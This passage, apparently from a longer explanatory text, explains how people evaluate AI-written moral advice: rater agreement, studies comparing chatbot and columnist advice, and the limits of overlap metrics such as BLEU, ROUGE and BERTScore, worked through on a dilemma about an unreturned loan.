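| What to do, after reading the consequences | 0.36 | 52 of 100 |
| What would benefit the person described | 0.92 | 94 of 100 |

The last column follows from the raw agreement that Shafiei and colleagues list for each pair of raters.

The same people gave all of these judgements about the same texts, so general carelessness or poor comprehension can't explain the low figures in the first two rows. All three could see that silence would suit the friend, but that doesn't settle what the teacher should do. Reading the consequences hardly improved agreement, which suggests that missing information about them wasn't the main problem either. Shafiei and colleagues attribute the low figures to the moral ambiguity of the dilemmas. They call the agreement "moderate", although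 a common convention labels anything from 0.21 to 0.40 only "fair".

They settled every disagreement by majority vote. On the first question, a single rater could therefore have reversed the label in 51 of the 100 dilemmas by changing their mind.

### Telling carelessness from principle

Strong agreement on factual questions shows that the raters generally understand what they read, but one rater may still be clicking at random on the harder questions. The evaluator can check individual raters by adding control questions with undisputed answers, such as "Who lent the money?", and by repeating some contested items a few weeks later. Suppose three raters produce these results.

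| Rater | Control questions right | Same judgement on repeated items | Sided with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Ben | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cal | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Ben disagrees with the majority most often, but he understands the material and judges consistently, so his votes belong in the results. Cal gets simple facts wrong and repeats his own judgements no more often than chance would predict. A rule that removed whoever disagreed most with the majority would remove Ben and keep Cal.

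Written reasons help with less obvious cases. If Ben explains each time that present need outweighs an old debt, another person could predict when he will dissent. Someone who passes the control questions but changes sides on the repeats may be torn, and a "not sure" option would record that better than excluding them would.

Very fast responses can also suggest that a rater wasn't paying attention. Meincke and colleagues discarded responses that came within 20 seconds and asked participants to write the sum of 3 and 2. They had also planned an attention check after each dilemma, but a programming error kept these checks from running, so their data may be noisier than intended. Evaluators should set the rules for excluding raters before seeing any grades, because they may otherwise be tempted to find fault with raters whose grades they don't like.

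### What raters have preferred

Several groups have used such methods to compare AI advice with human advice, and the AI has usually done at least as well. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, showed each of 404 people one question from an advice column with two replies. Participants found ChatGPT's reply more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnist's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, hid the sources from 299 US adults, who rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above human ones. Undergraduates had written the human evaluations, which set a lower bar than professional columnists would.

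*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with Appiah's. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and their ratings of the two for nuance did not differ significantly.

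The Wharton comparison is more informative about experts. Meincke and colleagues chose 20 dilemmas that the *Times* had published after GPT-4's release, so the model is unlikely to have seen Appiah's replies. In the best-known result, a panel of 100 lay people preferred the AI 59.6% of the time. MBA students chose it 51.3% of the time, and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%, but neither figure differs reliably from an even split. Only 11 of the experts made direct choices, and the uncertainty range is roughly 34% to 75%, so the experts as a group could easily have preferred Appiah. The larger main study also hid the source, and its figure of 53.7% likewise suggests a small advantage at most.

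Kilov and colleagues found that the choice of scenarios can reverse the result of comparing language models with people. In their first experiment, which used 12 scenarios from published collections, 590 people compared answers by six language models with answers by members of the public. Four of the models did significantly better than the public at identifying morally relevant features, and none did worse on any of the five questions. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and three of the models did significantly worse than the public at identifying those features. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a strength of −0.35, meaning its answer would beat a human one about 41% of the time. All six models are now old, so the reversal is better evidence about the tests than about current systems.

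The human answers in both experiments were better than typical ones because the researchers picked the best response to each scenario. In the second experiment, they added answers by professional philosophers, which they selected the same way. The 586 lay raters judged the philosophers' answers no better than the public's on any of the five questions.

### Whether preferred advice is better advice

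Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that Appiah attributed the Wharton result to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average" through its broad training. Terwiesch agrees. If they are right, raters may prefer advice that reads well and fits what most people already think, whether or not it is good.

The raters' preference can arguably be taken at face value because they read the reasons without knowing the source and could judge them for themselves. Readers judge columnists in much the same way. Anyone who dismisses the raters' preference entirely also has to dismiss Appiah's popularity as evidence that he gives good advice.

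The evidence on persuasiveness is mixed. A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), argues that style explains the high ratings for AI. Meincke and colleagues concede that they didn't separate the substance of the advice from its smooth delivery. In the experiment described in *Justification optional*, 1,269 people accepted advice no more readily when it came with reasons. This is evidence against the view that people follow advice because of its arguments, but accepting advice is different from judging its quality.

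Garcia and colleagues found that length and typos affected raters' guesses about the source but not their agreement. When they had a model shorten the AI texts and add typos, the raters' preference for AI answers to the most emotionally difficult dilemmas disappeared. This may reflect the change in style, but cutting an answer to under 120 characters probably also removes some of its reasons. The reversal that Kilov and colleagues found is the best evidence against a purely stylistic explanation. The models lost their advantage when the relevant features were harder to find, although they presumably wrote in much the same style both times.

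The "cultural average" is easier to test, although none of these studies tested it directly. An evaluator can ask raters for their own verdict before showing them any answers. Suppose 60 of 100 raters would remind the brother and 40 would keep quiet, and that 80% of each group prefers the answer that shares its verdict. Answer R then beats Answer Q by 56 to 44, close to the Wharton result, because more people already agreed with it. If most of the 40 also chose R, they would be choosing it for some reason other than agreement with its verdict.

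The philosophers' results are open to a similar doubt. Their answers may have been no better than the public's, or they may have been better in ways that lay raters didn't notice. Adding more lay raters would make the result more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Kilov and colleagues suggest having a model rephrase the human answers, or people rephrase the model's, so that the styles match. An evaluator could go further and plant a flaw in one of two matched answers, such as treating the loan as a gift. If raters don't mark that answer down, they aren't measuring the quality of the reasoning, even if they agree with one another.

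## Comparing an answer with reference answers

Once somebody has written References A, B and C, a program can score thousands of answers about the loan at almost no cost, whereas raters have to read every new answer. This helps explain why overlap metrics remain popular. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed recent papers on automatic summarisation and found ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore, a newer metric, in 44%.

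These metrics measure resemblance, so they track quality only if good answers resemble the references and bad ones don't. For the loan question, some good answers don't resemble the references and some bad ones do.

### Precision, recall and F1

The simplest overlap metric counts shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the answer. Either one is easy to maximise alone. The answer "Tell your brother" has a precision of 3/3 against Reference A but a recall of only 3/8. An answer that buried Reference A in a page of other advice would have perfect recall and very low precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

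F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The word-level F1 score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. "Tell your brother" scores 6/11, or 0.55, against an eight-word reference answer that contains all three of its words.

*SQuAD* (2016), a reading test with short factual answers, uses this measure but ignores punctuation and articles such as "the". (The loan example keeps the articles.) One person's answers, compared with other people's, had an average F1 of 86.8%. Partial credit suits most of the mismatches because they came from inessential words, as when one person wrote "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

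Single-word F1 ranks the two answers to the loan question the wrong way round, just as cosine similarity on plain word counts did. Answer P has no words in common with Reference A, so its F1 is 0. Answer Q only adds "not" to Reference A's eight words, so its precision is 8/9, its recall is 8/8 and its F1 is 16/17, or 0.94.

Cleaning the text before scoring can make this worse. According to *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022), evaluators commonly remove stop words (very frequent words such as "the" and "you") before computing F1. Some standard stop-word lists include "not". With such a list, Reference A and Answer Q are both reduced to "tell brother loan", so Q gets a perfect F1 score of 1.

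### Counting runs of words

Single-word F1 also ignores word order, so Reference A with its words in reverse order would score 1. BLEU and ROUGE reduce this problem by counting runs of consecutive words.

BLEU is based on precision, the share of the answer's runs of words that also occur in the reference, usually for runs of one to four words. A run counts no more often than it occurs in the reference, so repeating "brother" ten times doesn't raise the score. These are the counts for Answer Q against Reference A.

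| Length of run | Runs in Q | Also in Reference A | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 2 words | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 3 words | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 4 words | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |

BLEU then takes the geometric mean, the fourth root of the four precisions multiplied together, which is 0.66. If the answer is shorter than the reference, BLEU multiplies this mean by e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the answer. Without this penalty, an answer could score highly by copying just one phrase from the reference. Q is longer than Reference A, so its score remains 0.66.

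Q scores lower on BLEU than on single-word F1 because "not" interrupts several of the word sequences BLEU counts. Any other new word in the same place would have the same effect. For example, "You should now tell your brother about the loan" also scores 0.66 on BLEU, although it agrees with Reference A.

Because BLEU uses a geometric mean, a single precision of zero makes the whole score zero, which is a problem for short texts. The original BLEU metric avoids this by adding up the counts over a whole test set. Evaluators who need a score for each answer usually apply smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive numbers.

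ROUGE originally measured recall, since a summary should include what the reference includes, but researchers now often report it as an F1 score. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. All eight words of Reference A appear in order in Answer Q, so Q's ROUGE-L is 0.94 again. Its ROUGE-2 is 0.80.

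### Comparing meanings with BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) deals with paraphrase more directly. In its example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference.

Their metric uses a language model to compute an embedding for each word or word fragment. The embedding depends on the surrounding sentence, so "bank" gets a different embedding next to "river" than next to "loan". To compute recall, the program matches each word of the reference to the most similar word in the answer, measured by cosine similarity, and averages the similarities. To compute precision, it matches each word of the answer to the reference in the same way. F1 combines the two as before. In tests on 363 translation and image-captioning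 systems, the metric's scores correlated better with human judgements than earlier metrics' scores did.

P no longer scores 0 against Reference A, but Q still scores very high. Suppose each of the eight words Q shares with Reference A has a similarity of 0.95 to its counterpart, and "not" has a similarity of 0.60 to its nearest match. Recall is then 0.95, precision is (8 × 0.95 + 0.60) / 9, or 0.91, and F1 is 0.93. The word "not" reverses the verdict, but it has only a ninth of the weight in precision and none in recall. Zhang and colleagues' optional weighting gives rare words more influence, which would further reduce the effect of "not" because it is common.

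*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reports that BERTScore and BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings of text, both fail to distinguish sentences from their negations. The paper proposes NegBLEURT, a version of BLEURT with extra training on negated sentences, which handles them much better.

A fix for negation may not catch every reversed verdict. To build a test based on fables, *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) prompted a language model to write opposite morals that kept as many of the original words as possible. One example in the prompt swaps "prevention" and "cure" in "An ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure", so that the proverb favors cure. Both versions contain the same words, so their single-word F1 is 1. Reference C reverses Reference A in another way, since it never mentions telling the brother.

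### Using several references

Adding references gives a paraphrase more chances to match one of them. The evaluator then has several scores for each answer and needs a rule for combining them. This table gives the single-word F1 of the three answers, including Answer R, which weighs the borrower's need against the brother's ownership and says to tell the brother.

| Answer | Reference A | Reference B | Reference C | Best match | Average |
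|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Q | 0.94 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| R | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Under the best-match rule, P's score rises from 0 to 12/17, or 0.71, because P shares six words with Reference B. The extra references largely solve the paraphrase problem but not the negation problem, and Q still scores 0.94. Q and Reference C both say to keep quiet, but Q scores only 0.22 against Reference C. Q's 0.94 still comes from Reference A, which says the opposite. R scores lowest, and its closest match is Reference C. R rejects that reference's verdict but shares words with it because R concedes that the borrower needs the money.

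*SQuAD* and BERTScore both score an answer by its best match among the references. That makes sense when each reference is acceptable on its own. For a contested question, someone has to check that each one is defensible. Averaging treats the references as a sample of opinion and rewards answers near the middle of it, so it suits measuring opinion better than judging whether an answer is defensible. An exact copy of Reference A would average only 0.41, and its score would fall further if the evaluator added more references in favor of keeping quiet.

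BLEU doesn't follow either rule. It lets an answer match some runs of words in one reference and some in another, which is harmless if the references agree. On the loan question they disagree, so an incoherent answer can score well. An example is References A and C pasted together: "You should tell your brother about the loan. No, he has forgotten and you need the money." With all three references, this scores 0.87, compared with 0.66 for Q and 0.35 for P.

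The choice of references can also change which system looks best. *References Matter* used three collections of texts with several human-written summaries each, and ranked the same summarisation systems repeatedly against randomly drawn references. With one reference per text, BLEU and ROUGE rankings agreed only weakly to moderately from one draw to another, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. Rankings from BERTScore and other metrics based on meaning were more stable. The human-written summaries averaged only about 25 to 29 out of 100 on ROUGE-L when compared with one another. A single reference is probably an even worse guide to moral answers, which can also differ in their conclusions.

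Using more references tended to bring the metrics closer to human judgements of the summaries, but the correlations were still weak or absent for summaries written by recent language models.

### The Ethicist experiment

Bang and colleagues tried these metrics on real ethical advice in 2022, when language models were far less capable. They used Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a model with 178 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). An automatic step selected up to three ethical principles for each reader's question, and the model then wrote a passage guided by each one. They set aside 130 of the 1,295 Ethicist questions for testing.

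The raters didn't know which answer was the columnist's, and for each of the three qualities they could choose one answer, both or neither. The model's answers offered more than one perspective 62.31% of the time, were coherent 43.07% of the time and gave sound reasoning 64.61% of the time.

The model's overlap scores were low, averaging 32.13 on ROUGE-1, 3.68 on ROUGE-2, 52.29 on BERTScore and 1.84 on SacreBLEU, a standardised version of BLEU, all on a scale of 0 to 100. A ROUGE-2 of 3.68 means that the model and the columnist rarely used the same pair of consecutive words. Such low overlap is a poor reason to call the advice bad. One answer had a ROUGE-2 of just 0.01, although it discussed from two angles whether a classics department should give students extra credit for attending its conference.

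Bang and colleagues tested whether higher scores meant better answers by comparing answers more than half a standard deviation below a metric's average (the low group) with those more than half a standard deviation above it (the high group). The table shows the percentage of answers in each group that had each quality.

| Metric | Several perspectives | Coherent | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 62.50 → 67.65 | 45.83 → 50.00 | 68.75 → 70.59 |
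| BERTScore | 51.35 → 69.77 | 40.54 → 53.48 | 62.16 → 72.09 |
| SacreBLEU | 61.54 → 56.00 | 51.28 → 44.00 | 74.36 → 68.00 |

BERTScore did best, and answers with high SacreBLEU scores were slightly worse on all three qualities. Bang and colleagues concluded that metrics based on meaning are more promising for ethical questions. They also warned that any comparison with a reference can penalise an answer for relying on a different but valid principle.

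The evidence for BERTScore is weaker than the table suggests. The table's percentages come from groups of only 37 and 43 answers, so the largest gap is 19 of 37 against 30 of 43. Bang and colleagues report this gap as statistically significant at the 5% level, but a standard two-sided test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.09, and only a one-sided test gives one just under 0.05. The table also contains nine comparisons, so one borderline result is unsurprising. Length might also explain part of the gap, since longer answers have more room for a second perspective.

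Marcuzzo and colleagues also found a weak link between BERTScore and human ratings. They had three language models write morals for fables, and people rated how well each moral fitted its fable. The average ratings were between 3.66 and 3.83 out of 5, but the average BERTScore against the traditional moral was only 0.22 to 0.29. Ratings and BERTScore correlated at 0.28 to 0.35, depending on the model, so BERTScore accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Some of this gap is expected, because a moral can fit a fable well without being the traditional one. Style also affected the ratings, as with a fable whose moral is "Pride goes before destruction", where raters often preferred a more elaborate version to one that nearly repeated the original.

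### Checking scores against a random baseline

An overlap score is hard to interpret without knowing what an irrelevant answer would score. Suppose someone answers a different question, about a mistake at work, with "You should tell your boss about the error." This answer shares six of its eight words with Reference A, so its single-word F1 is 0.75. P, which answers the right question, scores at most 0.71.

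A random baseline measures how much of a score comes from coincidental similarity to the reference answers. The evaluator shuffles the answers so that each is paired with the wrong question, scores them again and averages the scores. Shuffling doesn't change the texts, so their length and style can't explain why correctly paired answers score higher.

In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) applied this test to opinion questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. They started with 15,000 popular questions and removed those that any of their models declined to answer, which left 11,528. The references were people's direct replies, with a median of 14 per question. Five small language models, with 7 to 10 billion parameters each, answered each question in under 50 words.

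| Metric | Range across the five models (%) | Random baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single words | 21.1–22.6 | 16.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 16.7–21.8 | 12.3 |
| BERTScore F1, raw | 85.3–86.6 | 84.2 |
| BERTScore F1, rescaled | 19.8–26.6 | 13.8 |
| Cosine similarity of whole texts | 28.6–29.2 | 4.7 |

A raw BERTScore of 86% doesn't show close agreement with the human replies, because mismatched answers get 84%. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed rescaling. They calculate *b*, the average score of a million random pairs of sentences, and replace each raw score *s* with (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*). If *b* is 0.80, for example, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change the order of the systems. Evaluators also still need a baseline from their own questions, since mismatched answers in the Reddit data got 13.8% even after rescaling.

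Krishnappa and colleagues wanted a metric that would both separate genuine answers from mismatched ones and show which model was better, but no metric did both well. They measured both abilities with Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cosine similarity separated genuine from mismatched answers very well, with a *d* of about 2, but gave the five models almost identical scores, with differences below 0.1. The precision part of BERTScore seemed better at comparing models, with a *d* of up to 0.63 between them, but was much weaker at separating genuine from mismatched answers, with a *d* of about 0.8.

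Krishnappa and colleagues suggest that this comes from how the metrics represent text, though they didn't test this explanation directly. Cosine similarity compares embeddings from models trained to give similar embeddings to texts on the same subject, so five relevant answers to one question all get nearly the same embedding.

Even BERTScore seemed able to rank the models mostly because their answers differed in length. The models' average answers ranged from 11.9 to 32.8 words, and BERTScore precision ranked the models almost exactly in order of length, with the briefest first. A short answer has few words that need a match in the reference. "Tell your brother", for example, has perfect precision against Reference A. Krishnappa and colleagues estimated how scores varied with length across all the answers, subtracted that effect and compared the models again. The largest difference between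 models fell from 0.63 to 0.09 for precision and from 0.53 to 0.11 for F1. If the shorter answers were better, this correction would also have removed some real difference in quality, but a ranking that mostly disappears after correcting for length is still weak evidence of quality.

MoverScore, which measures how far the embeddings of one text would have to move to match those of the other, was a partial exception. Its largest difference between models barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.34, but it was only moderately good at detecting mismatched answers.

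Krishnappa and colleagues also tried a contradiction-detection tool, which classifies each sentence of an answer as following from a human reply, contradicting it or doing neither. This is, in principle, what the loan question needs. The tool found contradictions in 21.8% to 35.9% of the comparisons, depending on the model, and in 23.9% of the mismatched ones, so some models appeared to contradict the replies less than random answers did. The tool wasn't designed for Reddit replies, which may explain part of this.

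Three AI judges from different developers then graded the answers to 1,000 of the questions from 1 to 5. Depending on the judge, genuine answers averaged 4.07 to 4.59 for relevance and 2.85 to 3.20 for how well they reflected the human replies. Mismatched answers averaged about 1.2 for relevance and 1.11 to 1.18 for reflecting the replies. The judges agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 for relevance and 0.85 for reflecting the replies. However, half of the graded items were mismatches that almost anyone would mark down, so these alphas are weak evidence that the judges agree on which of two genuine answers is better. The judges gave the models nearly the same scores for reflecting the replies. On relevance, they tended to favour the models that wrote longer answers, the reverse of BERTScore's bias.

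Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently ranked the five models by quality. The metrics may have failed to detect real differences, or the models may have been about equally good. The study also had no human ratings, so it can't show that any metric tracks quality. The replies were jokes, anecdotes and arguments from one forum's busiest discussions, and many of the questions, such as which Pop-Tart flavour is best for a beginner, had little to do with ethics.

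For moral questions, the random baseline has the further weakness that it tests only whether an answer is on the right subject. Q, the reversal of Reference A, passes that test easily. An evaluator can add a harder test by writing a paraphrase and a reversal of each reference and counting how often the metric scores the paraphrase higher. A metric that does so only half the time is no better than chance at recognising verdicts. For Reference A, single-word F1 gives the paraphrase, P, a score of 0 and the reversal a score of 0.94.

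### Matching claims instead of words

Another approach also uses precision and recall but calculates them from claims. The evaluator breaks the answer and the reference into separate claims, and a person or an AI judge decides which ones match. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that match a claim in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer includes.

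Reference A contains one claim, that the borrower should tell the brother. P contains two, that the borrower should be honest with him and should offer to repay. If the judge accepts that being honest means telling him, P has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/1 and an F1 of 0.67. Q's only claim contradicts Reference A, so its F1 is 0. Reference C contains three claims: the brother has forgotten, the borrower needs the money and, by implication, the borrower may keep quiet. Q matches the last of these, so its F1 against Reference C is 0.50.

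*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to arguments from three articles in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Models had to supply either an argument's conclusion from its premises or its premises from its conclusion. An AI judge matched their claims with the reference claims. Twelve models had average F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51, which looks like mediocre reasoning.

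Much of the shortfall arose because the models listed several conclusions when the reference contained only one. Asked for every conclusion that the premises supported, they often gave three to six. If one of five conclusions is right, recall is perfect but precision is 1/5, so F1 is only 0.33.

Compound claims caused a different problem. One reference conclusion was that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain. Models often split this into one claim about deception and another about promises. The judge compared each half with the whole, accepted neither, and scored an entirely correct answer 0. The same would happen if a reference answer about the loan were "tell him and offer to repay in parts" and a model listed these as separate steps. Splitting compound references before grading would prevent some of these errors, as would letting several claims in an answer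 jointly match one reference claim.

Kierans and colleagues tested whether clearer instructions would help. When they told models how many premises to supply, the F1 of Claude Opus 4.5 on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.49 to 0.67. Asking for only the most likely conclusion helped GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 0.20, because a model that gives only one answer scores zero if that answer is wrong. These large changes suggest that the original scores partly measured how well each model guessed the expected format.

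The scores also depend on the judge, whose agreement with a human rater was only moderate (kappa = 0.52). A single AI model wrote all the reference arguments. Experts removed the bad ones, but nobody added arguments the model had missed. Kierans and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, so it isn't clear how well a philosopher would do on the same test.

On contested questions, an answer can also lose marks for giving reasons that the reference's author left out, and better formatting can't solve this. Answer R makes about six claims: the brother may never miss the money, the borrower needs it, it belongs to the brother, he trusted the borrower, the borrower should tell him, and the borrower should ask for time. Only one of these appears in Reference A, so R's F1 is 0.29, less than half of P's. Reporting recall alone would remove the penalty for extra claims, but it would also reward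 an answer that listed every claim in all three references, including both "tell him" and "keep quiet". A slower but fairer method is to have a person read the unmatched claims and count only the false, irrelevant or contradictory ones against the answer, in which case R would probably lose nothing.

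## Sorting answers into categories

An evaluator who only needs to know what each answer recommends can sort the answers by recommendation and ignore other differences in wording. Answers P and R share few words, but both belong in the category "remind him", while Answer Q belongs in "keep quiet". The word "not" misleads overlap metrics, but it doesn't affect the sorting if whoever sorts the answers reads it correctly.

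### Fixed lists and free text

One procedure limits the possible answers from the start. Designers of systems that answer questions about pictures have often taken the most common answers in the training data, such as "yes", "two" and "red", and made the system pick one. Similarly, *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks language models about reporting a crime and requires "Yes" or "No", followed by a reason.

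If an evaluator can see a model's internal probabilities, the model doesn't have to write an answer. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) adds up the probabilities of four approving words, such as "Acceptable" and "Yes", does the same for four disapproving ones, and takes the natural logarithm of the first total divided by the second. If the totals are 0.30 and 0.10, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1, which counts as approval. The remaining 0.60 belongs to other words and isn't counted in the score, though some of it might be for "It", as the start of "It depends".

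In the other procedure, people or systems write their answers freely. A program can then assign each answer a category by searching for set phrases, or a person or an AI judge can read the answer and choose one.

### Who is at fault

A verdict is easiest to extract when writers label their own answers. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and commenters reply with the initials of one of five verdicts. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 626,714 of these verdicts on 32,766 stories. The shares below come from a subset of the stories.

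| Initials | Who is in the wrong | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | The author | 29.8% |
| NTA | The other party | 54.4% |
| ESH | Everyone | 4.8% |
| NAH | No one | 8.9% |
| INFO | Impossible to say without more information | 2.1% |

The first four verdicts depend on whether the author did wrong and whether the other party did. If the borrower posted the loan question and planned to stay silent, "remind him" would correspond to YTA. A commenter who would excuse the silence should choose NAH, not NTA, because the brother did nothing wrong by forgetting.

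Lourie and colleagues extracted the verdicts with search patterns that covered variants of the initials. When they checked 625 comments by hand, the average F1 across the five verdicts was 92%. The patterns did worst on INFO, missing 22% of the cases.

Unlabelled advice is much harder to sort, even for people. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two people sorted 100 such replies into the same five verdicts and agreed on only 66.1% of them (kappa = 0.57), though the sample deliberately included many ambiguous replies. Most disagreements were between blaming only the narrator and blaming everyone, or between blaming nobody and needing more information. When the only question was whether the narrator was at fault, agreement rose to 88.7%.

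### Stance and ethical theory

A stance category records whether an answer supports or opposes a claim, so the evaluator has to word the claim carefully. Someone who thinks reminding the brother would be kind but optional supports "The borrower should ideally tell him" and opposes "The borrower must tell him".

Evaluators can also sort answers by ethical theory. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) uses the most common division, between consequentialists, who judge an act by its results, and deontologists, who judge it by whether it respects duties and rules. The verdict alone doesn't show which theory an answer follows. "Tell him, because you owe him honesty" and "Tell him, or he will never trust you again" give the same advice, but the first gives a deontological reason and the second a consequentialist one.

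*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorts models' explanations into six stages of moral development, from avoiding punishment to following abstract principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the responses, roughly the reverse of the human pattern. But some models whose explanations used the language of those stages chose actions more typical of stages 3 and 4, so the sorting may partly measure vocabulary.

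Verdicts and reasons need separate categories. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) collected verdicts and reasons from people and language models for 500 moral judgements. The models' verdicts often matched the human majority, but even then their reasons differed from people's in the weight given to considerations such as harm, promise-keeping and what people deserve.

### Detecting moral values

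Many studies describe reasons by the moral values they mention, often using moral foundations theory, which groups moral intuitions under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The easiest way to detect these values is to count words from a list. "Honest" and "repay" both count towards fairness in the second version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary, so Answer P scores two for fairness. "You needn't be honest or repay him" would also score two, although it gives the opposite advice.

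Long answers also tend to get higher raw counts because they have more chances to include a listed word. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested three dictionaries on Reddit posts and found correlations of 0.59, 0.72 and 0.98 between a post's length and its number of listed words. If Answer P grew from 9 words to 90 and used fairness words at the same rate, its score would rise from 2 to 20.

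Dividing by length removes this correlation but leaves other faults. One 140-word post counted as being about authority because it contained "refuse" once. A dictionary also linked "father" to authority and "mother" to care, which reflects its compilers' assumptions more than the content of the posts.

Nguyen and colleagues built Mformer to avoid these problems. It consists of five classifiers, one for each foundation, trained on 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that people had labelled. Each classifier gives a text a score between 0 and 1. On new texts from the same sources, Mformer scored a text that expressed a foundation higher than one that didn't 83% to 85% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. On moral rules based on chatbots' replies, it did so only 65% to 75% of the time, which the researchers blame largely on unreliable labels.

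The choice of method can change a study's conclusions. In posts about family and marriage on r/AmItheAsshole, every moral foundation except fairness was prominent when measured with the word list, but only loyalty was prominent when measured with Mformer.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* counted dictionary words in six models' reasons for reporting or not reporting a crime, then calculated each moral foundation's share of those words. Using shares prevents a long answer from scoring higher on every foundation. To check whether length had still distorted the results, the paper also used Mformer, which is less sensitive to length. Mformer showed the same patterns, such as more emphasis on loyalty when models predicted what people would do than when they judged what was right. The paper gives no figures comparing the two methods, but their agreement makes length an unlikely explanation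 for the patterns.

The word shares may still be a poor measure of what matters to people. Four people chose the relevant foundations for 80 of the scenarios, and the correlation between their choices and the models' word shares was about 0.7 for loyalty but −0.54 for care. The models may weigh care differently from people, or "harm" and "safety" may be hard to avoid when writing about crime.

Researchers can also have a language model do the labelling. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) prompts a model to answer "true" or "false" for each of the five foundations. This method needs no word list, but its results depend on how well the model applies the theory.

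### When people split 60 to 40

Suppose 60% of a population would answer the loan question with "remind him" and 40% with "keep quiet". The majority label is "remind him", while a soft label keeps the full 60/40 split. Switching from one type of label to the other can reverse the ranking of systems, as it does for these three when each answers the question many times.

| System | Matches the majority label | Agrees with a random person | Total variation distance |
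|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "remind him" | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Says "remind him" 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 0 |
| Always says "keep quiet" | 0% | 40% | 0.6 |

The second system agrees with a random person 52% of the time, because both say "remind him" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both say "keep quiet" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). It reproduces public opinion exactly, yet does worse than the first system on both measures of agreement.

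Total variation distance compares two distributions *p* and *q* over the same categories:

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

For the first system, the distance is half the sum of |1 − 0.6| and |0 − 0.4|, or 0.4, so 40% of the system's answers would have to change category to match the population. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no category in common.

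Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, *m*:

JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average. If a distribution gives a category zero probability, that category adds nothing to the distribution's sum. When a population splits 60–40 and a system splits 100–0, the average is 80–20 and the divergence is 0.24. When the population splits 70–30 and the system splits 30–70, the divergence is only 0.12, although the total variation distance is 0.4 in both cases. The divergence is higher in the first case because the system never gives the minority's verdict. Its maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms and about 0.69 with natural logarithms, so evaluators should state which they used.

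Small groups of raters inflate both measures. Two random groups of five people from the same 60–40 population have an average total variation distance of 0.24 from each other. Evaluators therefore need to know how much groups of people differ from each other before they judge a model's distance from them. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports that, on its detailed categories, the distance between models' combined labels and people's was 0.49, close to the 0.45 between two groups of people. Randomised model labels scored 0.75.

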